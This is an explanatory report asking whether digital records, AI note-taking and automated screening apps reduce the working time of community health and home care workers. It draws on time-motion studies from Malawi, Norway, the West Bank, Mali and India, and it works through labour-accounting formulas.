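# Do digital screening and management tools reduce the labour of community care workers?

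## Who does care work in the community, and how its labour is counted

Community care is health care and practical help that people receive at home or in their neighbourhood rather than in a hospital or a care home. Two workforces provide much of it. Community health workers are lay or briefly trained people, many of them volunteers, who give basic health care and advice where they live, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. Home care workers are paid staff who help older or disabled people at home with washing, meals, medicines and safety checks. The term "frontline workers" covers both groups, but not managers, planners or specialists.

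Many governments and care providers have too few community care workers, which is partly why they buy digital records, automated screening, cameras, medicine dispensers and scheduling software. Whether these tools reduce labour depends on what the workers do all day and which parts of their time are counted.

### A health worker's day in Neno, Malawi

Neno is a poor, mostly mountainous district in southwestern Malawi. Its 1,233 community health workers cover every household. Each looks after 20 to 40 homes and should visit all of them once a month. *A time-motion study of community health workers delivering community-based primary health care* (Aron, Ndambo and colleagues, 2023) followed 64 of these workers in mid-2020. Four outside observers with no knowledge of the programme shadowed them through the day and timed each activity.

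On a monthly visit the worker greets the family, asks about each member's health, gives advice, screens for conditions such as tuberculosis and HIV, writes up the visit and reminds people of clinic appointments. The programme's designers allowed 45 to 60 minutes for this, but the median visit took 34 minutes. A visit included about six tasks, most of them short. The median was 6 minutes for a spell of health education, 3 for screening, 2 for record-keeping, and 1 each for introductions and reminders. The observers logged about ten visits per worker over at least three sessions, so a worker probably visits three or four households a day and spends about two hours in them.

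The workers receive a stipend of US$38 a month for this, meant to cover both time and transport. They have an average of 31 households each across the areas studied, so 34-minute visits add up to under 18 hours a month. This total excludes the time spent walking between houses, which Aron and colleagues did not measure but which matters in a district with few paved roads.

*A time-use study of community health worker service activities* (Tani, Stone and colleagues, 2016) recorded every ten minutes, between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., what 28 village workers in Tanzania were doing. The workers were salaried and earned about US$120 a month. They worked for only about 60% of the eight hours and spent the rest on farming, family and errands. Health education and promotion took about 43% of their working time, travel 27.8%, direct patient care 12.3%, and records and office tasks 7.8%. Some workers also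 treated people in the evenings and at weekends, which the study did not observe.

These figures vary considerably with terrain and programme design. *The costs of Suaahara II* reports that volunteers on a Nepalese nutrition programme spent 22% of their programme time travelling, ranging from 16% in the plains to 28% in the hills. In South Africa, *Community health workers' quality of comprehensive care* reports an average household visit of 13.5 minutes, well under half the Malawian figure. Many of those visits were to follow up patients with chronic conditions or deliver medicines.

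Pay varies just as widely, and Neno's stipend is only one arrangement. *Time motion study using mixed methods to assess service delivery* (Singh, Upadhyaya and colleagues, 2018) describes India's village health activists, who earn incentives instead of a salary and work alongside regular staff such as auxiliary nurse midwives. Ethiopia puts its health extension workers on the government payroll. In *Insights to optimizing health extension workers' time use and efficiency in Ethiopia*, Godana, Alemayehu and colleagues (2025) found that these workers spent two days a week at the health post, one on campaigns and two on home visits, and also had to collect health insurance premiums and attend political meetings.

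### A home care shift in northern Norway

Holm and Angelsen (2014), in *A descriptive retrospective study of time consumption in home care services*, reconstructed a week of home care in two Norwegian municipalities of about 10,000 people each. They took 420 planned shifts from December 2013, plotted the clients' addresses on a digital map and computed the driving times. Because the study used schedules, it doesn't capture late starts or time spent talking with clients beyond what was planned.

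Planned shifts averaged ten clients and ranged from one to 23. One weekday route of morning washing, showers, wound care, medicines and compression stockings left the worker 11 minutes after visits and driving for everything else, including legally required records. A route in the other municipality left 110 minutes. Another worker drove 15 km each way for a single 15-minute visit, although two colleagues were already going the same way.

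Norwegian home care staff earn a salary on a national scale, and it covers driving as well as care. In the UK, by contrast, half of home care workers were on zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work, in 2022/23, according to the Welsh Government's *Research Exploring Zero-hours Contracts and 'Call Clipping' in Domiciliary Care* (2026). Many employers also pay only for "contact time", the minutes inside the client's home. In Homecare Voices' *Behind closed doors*, a survey of 511 current and former workers, 72% were paid this way. The Resolution Foundation think tank's *Who cares* (2023) calculates that a typical worker on £11.07 an hour, with 12 minutes of travel for each contact hour, earned £9.20 an hour over all the time worked, 30p below the legal minimum for adults.

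### Where the hours go

Sweden has the best measurements of time with clients, because staff in many of its municipalities electronically log the start and end of each visit. *Exploring Digital Time Measurement in the Public Sector* (Jordahl and Persson, 2018) used these logs to compare the hours staff delivered in clients' homes with the hours they worked. The average share across 15 municipalities was 58%, but it varied widely between work groups. *En effektivare hemtjänst* (Jordahl, 2018), a newspaper article on the same study, reported that staff in nearly one group in five spent less than half their time with clients, while 6% of groups were above 75%.

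The Norwegian schedules allot 52% of working time to clients, 21% to driving and 27% to other work, including records. The client share is six points lower than in the Swedish data, but I would not make much of the gap. The Norwegian figure comes from plans, while the Swedish one comes from logged visits in municipalities that had bought the system and agreed to share their data.

How home care workers spend their time varies widely by grade. For *Who Is Doing What in Home Care Services?*, Helgheim and Sandbaek (2021) had staff in three rural Norwegian municipalities record their own day shifts for eight weeks, most of them on a phone app. Registered nurses spent 32% of their time on direct work with patients. Assistant nurses spent 48%, with another 29% on driving, and assistants without formal health training spent 70%. A tool that shortens paperwork could therefore save a nurse much more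 time than an assistant.

Every method of counting care work misses something. Being watched changes how people work, so researchers in Malawi observed each worker twice and discarded the first session. Workers who record their own time can forget to press stop, and Helgheim and Sandbaek deleted 399 entries with coding errors because an activity had been left running for more than a day. Singh and colleagues decided not to shadow India's village health activists, since much of their work happens in private conversations in people's homes.

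### An accounting formula

To compare tools it helps to write the working time of a service as a sum:

Total hours = visits × (minutes with the client + travel minutes) + records + responses to alarms and faults

"Total hours" means all the working time the service uses. The formula leaves out handover meetings and breaks, which are also part of a shift, because the tools mostly don't affect them. Each kind of tool is meant to reduce one or two of the terms but can increase another.

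| Kind of tool | What it should shrink | What it can enlarge |
|---|---|---|
| Digital records and automatic reports | Records | Records, if staff must also keep the paper version; minutes with the client, if they type during the visit |
| Automated screening and check-in calls | Minutes with the client, sometimes visits | Visits, when the screening finds new cases |
| Cameras, medicine dispensers and video visits | Visits, along with their travel | Responses to alarms and faults |
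| Scheduling software and time tracking | Travel minutes | Records, through logging in and out |

Holm and Angelsen's totals make it possible to apply the formula to one real service. The average shift was about 6 hours 35 minutes. Workers made just under ten visits per shift, each with 21 minutes for the client and 8½ minutes of travel, which comes to about 290 minutes. Record-keeping adds about 50 minutes, at the five minutes a visit that the local offices confirmed. The remaining 55 minutes or so must cover the handover, the break, any visits to assess new applicants, and any time spent on a client who falls and needs to go to hospital.

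More than half of the travel term is not driving. Holm and Angelsen allowed five minutes per visit for parking, finding equipment and getting in and out of the house, which leaves about 3½ minutes of driving per visit, or 35 minutes a shift. Helgheim and Sandbaek cite research in which route optimisation cut driving time by up to 29%, which in this service would save up to about ten minutes a shift. Replacing one home visit with a remote check would save nearly half an hour of the visiting worker's time, or somewhat less if she still has to visit someone next door. Someone may also have to look at the camera picture or answer the alarm, and that time belongs in the last term of the formula.

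By the same arithmetic, records and office tasks in the Tanzanian programme took roughly 22 minutes a day, or 7.8% of a working day of under five hours. An app that eliminated these tasks could free at most that much time each day.

Time with the client is harder to reduce than the formula suggests, because the worker often does not control it. In a survey by Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare, Socialstyrelsen (2025), 48 of 88 municipalities set a time for each activity when they commissioned home care. In 44% of those 48, the responsible manager agreed that staff should follow the time as exactly as possible. If the order sets 20 minutes for a shower, a quicker way of showering someone does not reduce that time until somebody rewrites the order.

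### Five things that "reducing labour" can mean

People who say that a tool reduces labour may have any of five quantities in mind, and these do not have to move together.

Task time is the number of minutes that one piece of work takes, such as one visit or one record. Time-motion studies measure it, and it is the easiest to change. Total hours are the left-hand side of the formula. A tool can cut task time without reducing total hours if the worker uses the freed time for something else or if another term in the formula grows.

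Reducing the number of staff employed is a further step beyond saving time. If a service saves ten minutes a shift for each of forty workers, it saves more than six hours a day, nearly a full shift, but that time is spread across forty people and nobody's job has become unnecessary. Displacement, a fall in paid hours or jobs because a tool does the work, requires managers to combine the saved minutes and then cut those hours instead of using them for other work.

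The cost of a care worker's time to the employer depends on how the worker is paid. A Norwegian municipality pays its staff for driving, so a shorter route frees time it has already paid for. A British employer that pays only for contact time saves no wages, but the worker gets home earlier. In Neno the stipend is the same however long the visits take. Jordahl, Blix and colleagues (2023) point out in *Time tracking in home care* that the average cost per client reflects both the cost of an hour and the number of hours delivered, so a rise may mean that the service has become less productive or that clients are getting more care.

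Strain, the pressure that workers feel, can change independently of other measures of labour. In the two municipalities Holm and Angelsen studied, 22% and 14% of planned routes did not fit into the shift. Once they added time for records, the figures rose to 37% and 32%. On a route like that, a tool that saves five minutes a visit brings the day closer to the contracted hours rather than creating spare time. This may be a real relief to the worker, but it will not show up in any staffing total. On a route with time to spare, the worker may be given another client because of the same saving, and so be busier than before.

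### Why minutes can fall and hours stay level

Most community care services do not meet all the demand for their work. A service with a waiting list or missed visits will usually use any time it saves to reduce that backlog rather than to cut staff hours.

In Sweden, a municipal care manager approves a number of care hours for each client, and services do not always deliver all of them. In Jordahl and Persson's data, the groups that spent more of their working time with clients delivered a larger share of the approved hours, and their clients were no less satisfied. This is a correlation in a small sample of municipalities, and Jordahl himself urges caution, but it is what one would expect if extra capacity goes into care that clients were already owed.

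*Understanding the adult social care market in England* (Li and Hussein, 2026) reports that councils approve any form of public funding for fewer than half of requests for state-funded care. The share of older people with long-term care paid for by their council fell from 8.2% in 2003/04 to 3.6% in 2023/24, according to *The state of health care and adult social care in England 2024/25*, by the national care regulator, CQC. These figures don't measure need precisely, because some of the people councils turn down have too much money to qualify. Freeing an hour of a care worker's time also doesn't by itself give a council the budget to approve more care. Vacancies are a more direct measure of the shortage of workers. Skills for Care estimates that 9.1% of home care posts were vacant in 2025/26 (quoted in Homecare Association, 2026).

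The gap is even wider in Malawi, which aims for one salaried health surveillance assistant, the grade above Neno's volunteers, for every 1,000 people but had only 0.55 in 2021. Chinkhumba, Low and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing community health workers' time allocation for a cervical cancer screening*, timed 37 of these assistants before and after they took on a new cervical screening service. The new work took up 11.4% of their time, and most of it displaced activities unrelated to work, such as personal calls and chatting. The comparison is weakened by the loss of 44 of the study's original 81 assistants, mostly to Covid vaccination duty. Still, it shows why total hours are a poor measure of labour for salaried staff. Their contracts fix the length of the day, so a new task or tool mainly changes how they spend it.

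Total hours can also rise. Automated telephone calls may save a worker a few minutes on a screening round but, in the same week, identify three people who need unplanned visits.

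## Digital records and automatic reports

Record-keeping takes a modest share of most frontline workers' time, but software can shorten it more directly than it can shorten the time spent helping a client shower or driving to a visit. Much of the writing in a paper system repeats facts already recorded in another book, and workers then have to count them up for reports.

### How paper repeats the work

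Kirk, McClair and colleagues (2021), in *Introduction of digital reporting platform to integrate community-level data*, describe the paper system that community health workers used in the Mopti region of Mali. Each visit was recorded or reported four times, and only the first record added new information. A worker who saw a child with a fever, for example, filled in a form for that child and marked the visit in a register. At the end of the month he added up his clients in a single report and took it in person to the head of the local health centre. The head checked it and typed the totals for all the workers he supervised into DHIS2, a free web-based system that more than 50 countries use for health statistics.

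With a digital record, the worker enters each visit once on a phone, tablet or computer, and the software produces the other records and reports from that entry.

| Step | On paper | Digital record with automatic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Record the visit | Worker fills in a form | Worker answers the same questions on a screen |
| Keep a register | Worker copies key facts into a book | Software lists the clients |
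| Check a client's history | Worker looks through old forms | Worker searches for the client |
| Write the monthly report | Worker counts and adds up | Software counts |
| Send it on | Worker delivers the report and a supervisor types in the totals | Device sends the data when it has a connection |

Supervisors also save time because they no longer have to type in other people's totals. A study that times only the community health workers will miss this saving.

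The time that paper takes for each client can be written as a sum:

Paper minutes per client = form + register + (monthly report ÷ clients seen that month)

A digital system can replace the form, the register and each client's share of the monthly report with one entry on a screen. This saves time if the entry is quicker than the three paper tasks together, even if typing is slower than handwriting. But if the health ministry keeps the forms and the register, the worker has to make the screen entry as well and spends longer on every client than before.

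### The West Bank trial

The best measurement of the labour saved comes from government clinics in the West Bank. In *eRegTime*, Venkateswaran, Nazzal and colleagues (2022) compared clinics that used a digital registry for pregnant women with clinics that stayed on paper. Both groups came from a larger cluster-randomised trial that had assigned the registry by chance, so the digital clinics are unlikely to have been better run to begin with.

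Nurses and midwives used the registry through a web browser on a desktop computer. It contained the same questions as the paper record, so any saving did not come from a shorter form. It also prompted staff with advice based on national guidelines. In a paper clinic, the nurse spent the morning filling in each woman's record, a register of key indicators and a handbook that the woman kept. In the afternoon she typically compiled public health reports by going back through the records and registers. In a digital clinic, the software could produce those reports. The register and the handbook stayed on paper in both groups, so staff in digital clinics still had some copying to do.

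Four observers with tablets followed one nurse or midwife per clinic for a full working day, or two days in six of the clinics, between August and December 2018. They knew which clinics had the registry, but not which of their timings the researchers were interested in. They watched 241 consultations in 22 clinics, 118 with paper records and 123 with digital ones. The main outcome was time spent on health information, which meant finding, reading and writing records and some of the talking that went with it. It also included a share of any time the nurse or midwife spent on the registers after the last client had left.

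Venkateswaran and colleagues report these averages. The adjusted ratio is digital time divided by paper time, after accounting for visit type, clinic size and whether the clinic had a laboratory. The interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

| Minutes per consultation | Paper | Digital | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work on health information | 9.84 | 6.64 | 0.70 (0.59–0.82) |
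| The same, first visits only | 18.91 | 15.26 | 0.96 (0.61–1.50) |
| The same, follow-up visits only | 8.10 | 5.72 | 0.69 (0.60–0.79) |
| Writing | 8.48 | 5.50 | 0.68 (0.56–0.83) |
| Reading | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.92 (0.73–1.15) |
| Finding files and test results | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.30 (1.16–1.45) |
| Client care | 4.91 | 5.01 | 0.85 (0.64–1.13) |
| Whole consultation | 15.56 | 11.99 | 0.74 (0.60–0.90) |

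The digital clinics spent about 30% less time on health information, and the true saving was plausibly at least 18%. Nearly all of the saving came from less time spent writing. If the digital clinics had seen the same mix of visits as the paper clinics, the saving would have been roughly 2.5 minutes, rather than the 3.2 suggested by the raw averages. The paper clinics happened to have more first visits (19, against 11 in the digital clinics), which take more than twice as long as follow-ups.

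First visits showed no clear saving. At a first visit the nurse has to enter everything about a new pregnancy, whichever system she uses, while at a follow-up visit the earlier entries are already on the screen and she adds only what is new. But the study included only 30 first visits, and the interval, from a 39% saving to a 50% increase, is too wide to show whether there was a saving.

Finding files took about 14 seconds longer per consultation on the computer. Venkateswaran and colleagues suggest that this is because nurses must type in two or more pieces of identifying information to find a client. Consultations got shorter, but time on client care did not measurably change. There is no sign here that computers took nurses' attention away from patients, as some health workers fear, or that nurses spent the saved minutes on longer care.

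The observers saw eight or nine consultations per clinic per day, so the saving is between 20 and 30 minutes a day. The clinics provided the service on only about two days a week, so the nurse concerned saves at most an hour a week. That is useful to her, but too little for a clinic to employ fewer nurses.

Venkateswaran and colleagues timed the nurses 18 months after the clinics got the registry, when staff had already learned to use it. The setting was also favourable because the West Bank had no donor-run programmes for maternal and child health, so one set of automatic reports was enough. In many poorer countries, donors run their own maternal health programmes and want separate reports from each clinic.

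Results elsewhere are more mixed. Venkateswaran and colleagues cite a study of clinics in Jordan that found no significant difference in consultation length between paper and electronic records, which they attribute to the sample being too small. They also cite a study in Tanzania and Ghana in which antenatal care took longer after clinics got decision-support software. But in Kenya, a digital system saved health workers time when it replaced duplicate paperwork.

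The larger problem for this report's question is that the trial observed clinic nurses and midwives. None of them travelled to clients' homes, used a phone there or lost the network during a visit. Health information also took up 63% of a consultation in the paper clinics, whereas in Neno, the Malawian district in the previous section, a typical spell of record-keeping lasted 2 minutes in a 34-minute visit. If a digital record cut those 2 minutes by the same 30%, a worker would save 36 seconds per visit, or under 20 minutes a month across 31 households. Automatic monthly reports could save more time, but Aron and colleagues timed only the visits.

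### When the paper stays

Kirk and colleagues set out to replace community health workers' paper records in Mali with tablets, but the workers ended up using both. The study gave tablets with the DHIS2 app to workers in two districts and compared them with workers in two other districts who used only paper. The Ministry of Health was worried about losing data, so the workers with tablets also had to keep filling in the paper forms and registers, a practice known as double entry. One worker with a large village described registering 60 children a month on a card, in the register and in the tablet. He had given up copying part of it because doing it all would have meant "sleepless nights".

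The researchers surveyed 62 workers with tablets and 79 without, in autumn 2018 and again in January 2020. The median number of household visits in the past month rose from 4 to 18.5 among workers with tablets and from 3 to 5 in the comparison group. Health talks rose from 3 to 5 a month in the tablet group and fell from 4 to 2 in the comparison group. The tablet group's average working week grew from 41.9 to 58.0 hours, while the comparison group's went from 52.1 to 54.3. At the end, 42 of the 62 workers with tablets said that the tablet had increased their workload, and 20 said that it had reduced it.

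Double entry is unlikely to have added 11 hours to the working week, which is the difference between the two groups after statistical adjustment. Eleven hours a week is nearly 50 hours a month, and the extra household visits account for perhaps eight of those, if a visit takes about as long as in Neno. Spread over 60 children, the remaining 40 hours or so would mean about 40 minutes of extra work per child, which is far too long for copying a form.

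These figures are believable on the direction of the change but not on its size. They are all the workers' own estimates, and the tablet group started ten hours a week below the comparison group, so part of the rise may be a difference in how people answered the question. Some of it may also be real work of other kinds. A fault in the app stopped the tablets from syncing at first, and the workers had to re-enter three months of data from their paper copies. Most also reported poor networks, no phone credit or flat batteries.

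The rise in visits is also hard to interpret, and Kirk and colleagues call the link between the tablets and the workers' performance unclear. One worker said his village chief and imam had been very pleased to see him with a tablet, so extra standing may have encouraged some workers to make more visits. Project staff also visited the tablet group to help with technical problems, and that attention may have had an effect too. Whatever the cause, output and total hours rose together.

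More than 90% of the workers with tablets wanted to report by tablet alone, and none wanted to go back to paper alone. Yet fewer than half had entered all of the previous month's data in the tablet. The double entry they complained about was therefore incomplete, and completing it would have taken them more time.

The same pattern appeared more recently in Rwandan health centres. For *Pregnant women's and health workers' perceptions and experiences*, Habtu, Barreix and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 nurses and midwives and 13 heads of centres in December 2024, eight months after the centres began using a new digital module for antenatal care. The tablet-based module included guideline prompts, text-message reminders for pregnant women and automatic reports. Several heads of centres praised the reports, which had previously required counting by hand. But the paper registers stayed in use,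 and staff said they were now doing the work twice.

The software also caused delays. Staff said it was slow to move from one page to the next, and some wrote the consultation in the book first and typed it in after work. The module was supposed to work offline, but it still needed a connection for signing in and transferring data. One midwife said that she and her colleagues sometimes completed the forms at home, where the internet was better. A time-motion study in the clinic would miss this after-hours work, which may also have been unpaid.

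The reminders also moved a little work to community health workers. One centre head said the centre relied on these workers to find pregnant women who had no phone or had changed their number. Habtu and colleagues also report that a configuration fault stopped some messages from going out.

These interviews include no timings, and staff impressions can differ from measured times. Rwandan staff liked being able to call up a woman's earlier visits immediately, without searching the registers. In the West Bank, however, finding files was the only activity that observers timed as slower on the computer. Even if a computer search takes a few seconds longer, it may feel like an improvement to someone who remembers hunting for a lost form.

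### AI note-taking in social work

The newest tools write the record themselves. So far, their main users in English social care are social workers, who assess what help a person needs and arrange it. Social workers are not frontline workers in the sense used here, but their experience is the best guide to what the same software might do for home care staff.

The social worker records a conversation on a phone or laptop. Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording, and a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, summarises the transcript or uses it to fill in the council's standard assessment form. The social worker reads and corrects the draft, then puts it into the case file, which can involve copying. MHCLG Digital's *Introducing Local AI* (2026), a blog post from the ministry responsible for local government, notes that many frontline council staff spend a lot of time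 re-entering the same data in several systems. A tool that drafts a note but doesn't connect to those systems doesn't reduce that work.

Social workers do a lot of writing that digital tools could reduce. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, cite an estimate that social workers spend at least 68% of their time working with text. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, puts their direct contact with people at about 20% of the week. Parker, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, also reports that 85 local authorities were using one transcription tool in 2025.

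According to a Department of Health and Social Care press release, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), an AI tool cut administrative time by 63% in Swindon council's adult social care service. The average time to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5, and the assessment conversation fell from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes.

The press release does not explain how these numbers were obtained, how many assessments they cover, or whether the 1.5 hours includes checking the draft. The fall in write-up time alone is 62.5%, so the headline figure may describe only assessments and not all of a social worker's administration. The press release also counts an hour less of conversation as a benefit, which is odd because the tool is supposed to give staff more time with people. Conversations may be shorter because social workers no longer stop to take notes, or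 because they now cover less.

The same press release reports that an AI assistant in Peterborough, which answers staff questions using the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist, saves about 15 minutes per interaction. Over the 1,200 questions it had answered, that is 300 hours, or about eight weeks of one full-time job. The press release gives no method for this figure either. The saving depends on what staff would otherwise have done, which is usually a guess.

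*Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording*, a report by the National Workload Action Group for the Department for Education, found that social workers record more than they need to, and so spend more time on recording than necessary. The effort of writing was the main thing that kept notes short, and software that drafts a long note in seconds removes it. Colleagues who later take over the case still have to read the notes.

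### The time that checking takes

Eichler (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils, and that many of them said AI tools saved them time. They also described errors they had caught, which according to Parker ranged from garbled names to false reports that someone had suicidal thoughts. An error of that kind in a case file could affect decisions about a person's care for years. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from the British Association of Social Workers, quotes the researchers' warning that staff may face professional or legal repercussions for mistakes in notes that AI has written.

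So somebody has to check, and the time this takes belongs in the sum:

Time saved = minutes to write the note by hand − minutes to check and correct the AI draft − minutes to move it into the case file

According to Parker, some social workers in the institute's study spent a few minutes checking a draft and others spent hours. Half an hour of checking still leaves a large saving on a four-hour assessment, but ten minutes may cancel out the time saved on a short note about a phone call. People who are pleased with a tool may also remember the writing they avoided better than the checking they did, which is a reason to treat their estimates with caution. How carefully workers check also matters, because the easiest way to save more time is to read the draft less closely.

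Parker wrote in February 2026 that independent, systematic evaluations of the different tools were lacking, and that councils short of money had moved quickly through light pilots. To match the West Bank trial, an evaluation would need observers or computer logs to time the whole process from the conversation to the finished file, for similar cases with and without the tool. It would also have to count corrections made days later. Most social workers in the institute's study were enthusiastic about these tools, but user surveys cannot measure how many minutes the tools save.

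The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), published jointly with the Department of Health and Social Care on 20 November, is national guidance for children's and adults' services in England. It is non-statutory, so it creates no new legal duty, and it is aimed mainly at local authorities, although its principles also apply to other care organisations. The press release describes it as a single national reference point on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. Professional oversight matters most for counting labour. If a professional has to oversee what the tool writes, checking will always take some time. Better software may reduce that time, but a council can't plan as if it were zero.

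Care providers, who employ home care workers, already had separate advice in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), published in September. *Using AI in adult social care* discusses software that writes care plans and assessments. It requires a member of care staff to review any plan written with AI's help, and says there is limited evidence that such software can produce truly personal plans. It says only that the software "may" cut administrative work, and adds that many providers have yet to use AI.

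Ordinary digital records are much more common. Four in five English care providers now use them, covering almost 90% of the people who receive care, according to the Department of Health and Social Care. The department's press release claims "millions more caring hours" as a result but gives no calculation. Digital records plausibly save time in the office, because managers no longer have to collect paper notes from clients' homes. Care workers probably save less. The Norwegian schedules in the previous section allowed about five minutes per visit for records, or 50 minutes in a ten-visit shift. Halving that with digital or AI-written notes would save the worker 25 minutes a shift, but only if they could read and correct each note in the remaining two and a half minutes.

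## Automated screening and check-in calls

Unlike record-keeping software, screening software changes the visit itself. A health worker records a cough on a phone or films a newborn, and an app quickly gives a result that would otherwise need a laboratory, a specialist or a set of scales. In an automated check-in call, a computer rather than a worker phones an older person who lives alone, asks about sleep and meals, and sends any worrying answer to a member of staff.

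In both cases the software does one step of a longer job. How much labour it saves depends on who did that step before and how much work its results create for the people who do the rest.

### Who does each step of a screening round

In a pilot in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, auxiliary nurse midwives went door to door with a cough-analysis app. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, the app estimated each person's risk of tuberculosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and asthma from cough sounds recorded on a smartphone. People at risk then went for a laboratory test, a chest X-ray or a breathing test, and a medical officer handled the follow-up.

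Most community screening has much the same steps:

| Step | What it involves | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Find people | Go from house to house, explain the test, get consent | Frontline worker |
| Take the measurement | Record the cough, ask about symptoms | Frontline worker |
| Read the measurement | Judge whether it looks like disease | Software, in place of a specialist or a first laboratory test |
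| Flag | List the people at high risk | Software |
| Follow up | Explain the result, persuade the person to get tested, return if nobody is home | Frontline worker |
| Refer | Confirm or rule out the disease, start treatment | Laboratory staff and doctors |

The frontline worker does three of the six steps, and the software usually does none of those three. In South First's *Andhra Pradesh pilots AI tools to screen TB, anaemia, cataract*, officials said workers could now screen people "without immediately relying on laboratory diagnostics", which saves laboratory time. Software that reads chest X-rays or photographs of the eye also saves the time of radiologists and eye doctors. Someone still has to take the machine to the village or bring the villagers to it.

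### False positives as a source of work

The follow-up step can take as long as the testing. The numbers below are invented, but they show how this happens.

Suppose a worker uses an app to screen 1,000 people for a disease that ten of them have. The app has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of people who are ill, so it flags nine of the ten. Its specificity is also 90%, meaning that it clears 90% of people who are healthy, so it wrongly flags 99 of the other 990. The worker therefore has 108 people to follow up, and only one in twelve of them has the disease.

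If each follow-up takes 45 minutes, the worker spends 81 hours on it, against 83 hours on the testing itself. In general:

Follow-up hours = people screened × [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)] × minutes per follow-up ÷ 60

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters most to the worker:

| Invented case, 1,000 people | Flagged | Truly ill among them | Follow-up hours | Testing and follow-up hours per case found |
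|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% ill, sensitivity 90%, specificity 90% | 108 | 9 | 81 | 18 |
| Specificity raised to 98% | 29 | 9 | 22 | 12 |
| Sensitivity raised to 98% | 109 | 10 | 82 | 17 |
| 5% ill instead of 1% | 140 | 45 | 105 | 4 |

When a disease is rare, nearly all the follow-up work comes from healthy people the app has flagged. One extra percentage point of specificity saves the worker more than seven hours, while an extra point of sensitivity adds less than five minutes. Developers can usually trade one for the other by changing the score at which the app flags someone. A health ministry that wants to miss as few cases as possible will choose a low threshold, which means more visits for the frontline worker.

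Whether the app saves labour also depends on what it replaces. Suppose the worker used to screen by asking about symptoms, and the questions picked up 70% of the people who were ill and correctly cleared only 80% of the rest. That method would flag 205 people and take 154 hours of follow-up, so the app would save over 70 hours. If there was no screening before, the app adds 164 hours of work. In the formula for total hours, testing adds to the minutes with the client, and each follow-up can add a visit.

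These are large amounts of time for a stretched workforce. The seven Malawian health centres that Chinkhumba and colleagues studied had an average of one health surveillance assistant for every 5,231 people. One round of the invented programme for that many people would take an assistant about 860 hours, or more than 21 weeks of full-time work. With 98% specificity, it would take just under 14 weeks.

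### Field evidence from India

The largest tuberculosis programmes of this kind are in India, and their published figures are mostly counts of people and cases. Wadhwani AI, a non-profit institute, developed the Cough Against TB app with the government's Central TB Division. The app works offline and combines the sound of a person's cough with their answers about symptoms. The institute says the app is active in 16 states, has identified more than 20,815 people with possible tuberculosis and has raised diagnoses by 12–16%. According to the institute's *Community Health Officers Lead the Charge for Statewide AI Based TB Screening*, workers had used the app to screen over 100,000 people by September 2024, including in the mountains of Nagaland, where testing is hard to reach.

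These numbers give some idea of how much follow-up the app generates, though none of them measures working time. If each follow-up took 45 minutes, a figure invented for illustration, following up 20,815 people with possible tuberculosis would take about 15,600 hours. The programme aims to increase diagnoses, but more diagnoses also mean more work, because tuberculosis treatment lasts for months and patients need support throughout.

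Savings in cost or turnaround do not necessarily mean savings of labour. Another Indian cough app, Swaasa, has screened more than 400,000 people. According to studies cited in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, it cut costs by 50–60% and turnaround by 40–50% compared with traditional screening. Turnaround, the time a patient waits for a result, can fall by half while the worker spends just as long on each visit, because most of the wait may be the time a sample takes to reach a laboratory.

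Newborn measurement is more likely to save frontline time, since the worker used to take the readings herself. In India, village health activists called ASHAs weigh and measure babies at home. With the app Shishu Maapan, also from Wadhwani AI, the activist films the baby and the software estimates weight, length, and head and chest circumference. One activist says in Magzter's *How AI Is Reshaping Child Health in India* that carrying scales and tapes was difficult and that she now carries only the phone. The lighter load makes her work more comfortable, especially on foot. It is less certain that the app saves time, because she still has to travel to the house, undress the baby, lay it on a cloth sheet and film it in an arc.

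The app can't have saved workers much time so far. Wadhwani AI has trained more than 635 activists and collected data on a few thousand newborns, or fewer than ten babies per trained worker. Even if the app saved five minutes per baby, which is my guess and probably a generous one, the average worker would have saved less than an hour in total.

The app also adds to ASHAs' many other duties. India has over a million ASHAs, each overseeing hundreds of cases, according to New Lines Magazine's *India's Digital Health Push Is Overworking Its Front Line Women*. They now keep digital health records as well. CNA's *As AI reaches rural India* (2026) similarly notes that using tuberculosis and newborn tools widely requires fitting them into the routines of workers who are already stretched.

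### Uganda, Rwanda and the one study that timed workers

In Uganda, volunteers called Village Health Teams are often the first to see outbreaks of fever, which health officials want to detect early. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that an AI-assisted surveillance system tested in four districts closely matched the volunteers' judgements. This is good evidence that the system detects what experienced people would, but it is little evidence about labour, because the volunteers used for comparison were doing the work anyway. Such a system could replace a volunteer's judgement about a fever, but she would still have to visit the house.

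Rwanda's approach is closer to a labour-saving design. *Implementation and evaluation of a community health workers led digital integrated diseases* describes a screening tool that is part of the national electronic record for community health workers. The tool is meant partly to reduce unnecessary referrals, which is the same as raising specificity in the invented example. Most of the benefit would go to patients, who would avoid a wasted journey, and to clinic staff, who would see fewer healthy people.

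The clearest timings of community screening come from a Malawian programme without AI, studied by Chinkhumba and colleagues. Assistants offered women a kit to take their own sample for a cervical cancer test. A laboratory did the reading, much as software does in the Indian programmes. The assistants counselled women, carried samples to the health centre, brought back results and referred those who tested positive, which took up 11.4% of their time. The share of time they spent on family planning, the service through which the programme offered the test, also rose, from 6.8% to 11.9%. The new test could plausibly have led to more family planning conversations, but the before-and-after design can't establish that screening caused this second increase.

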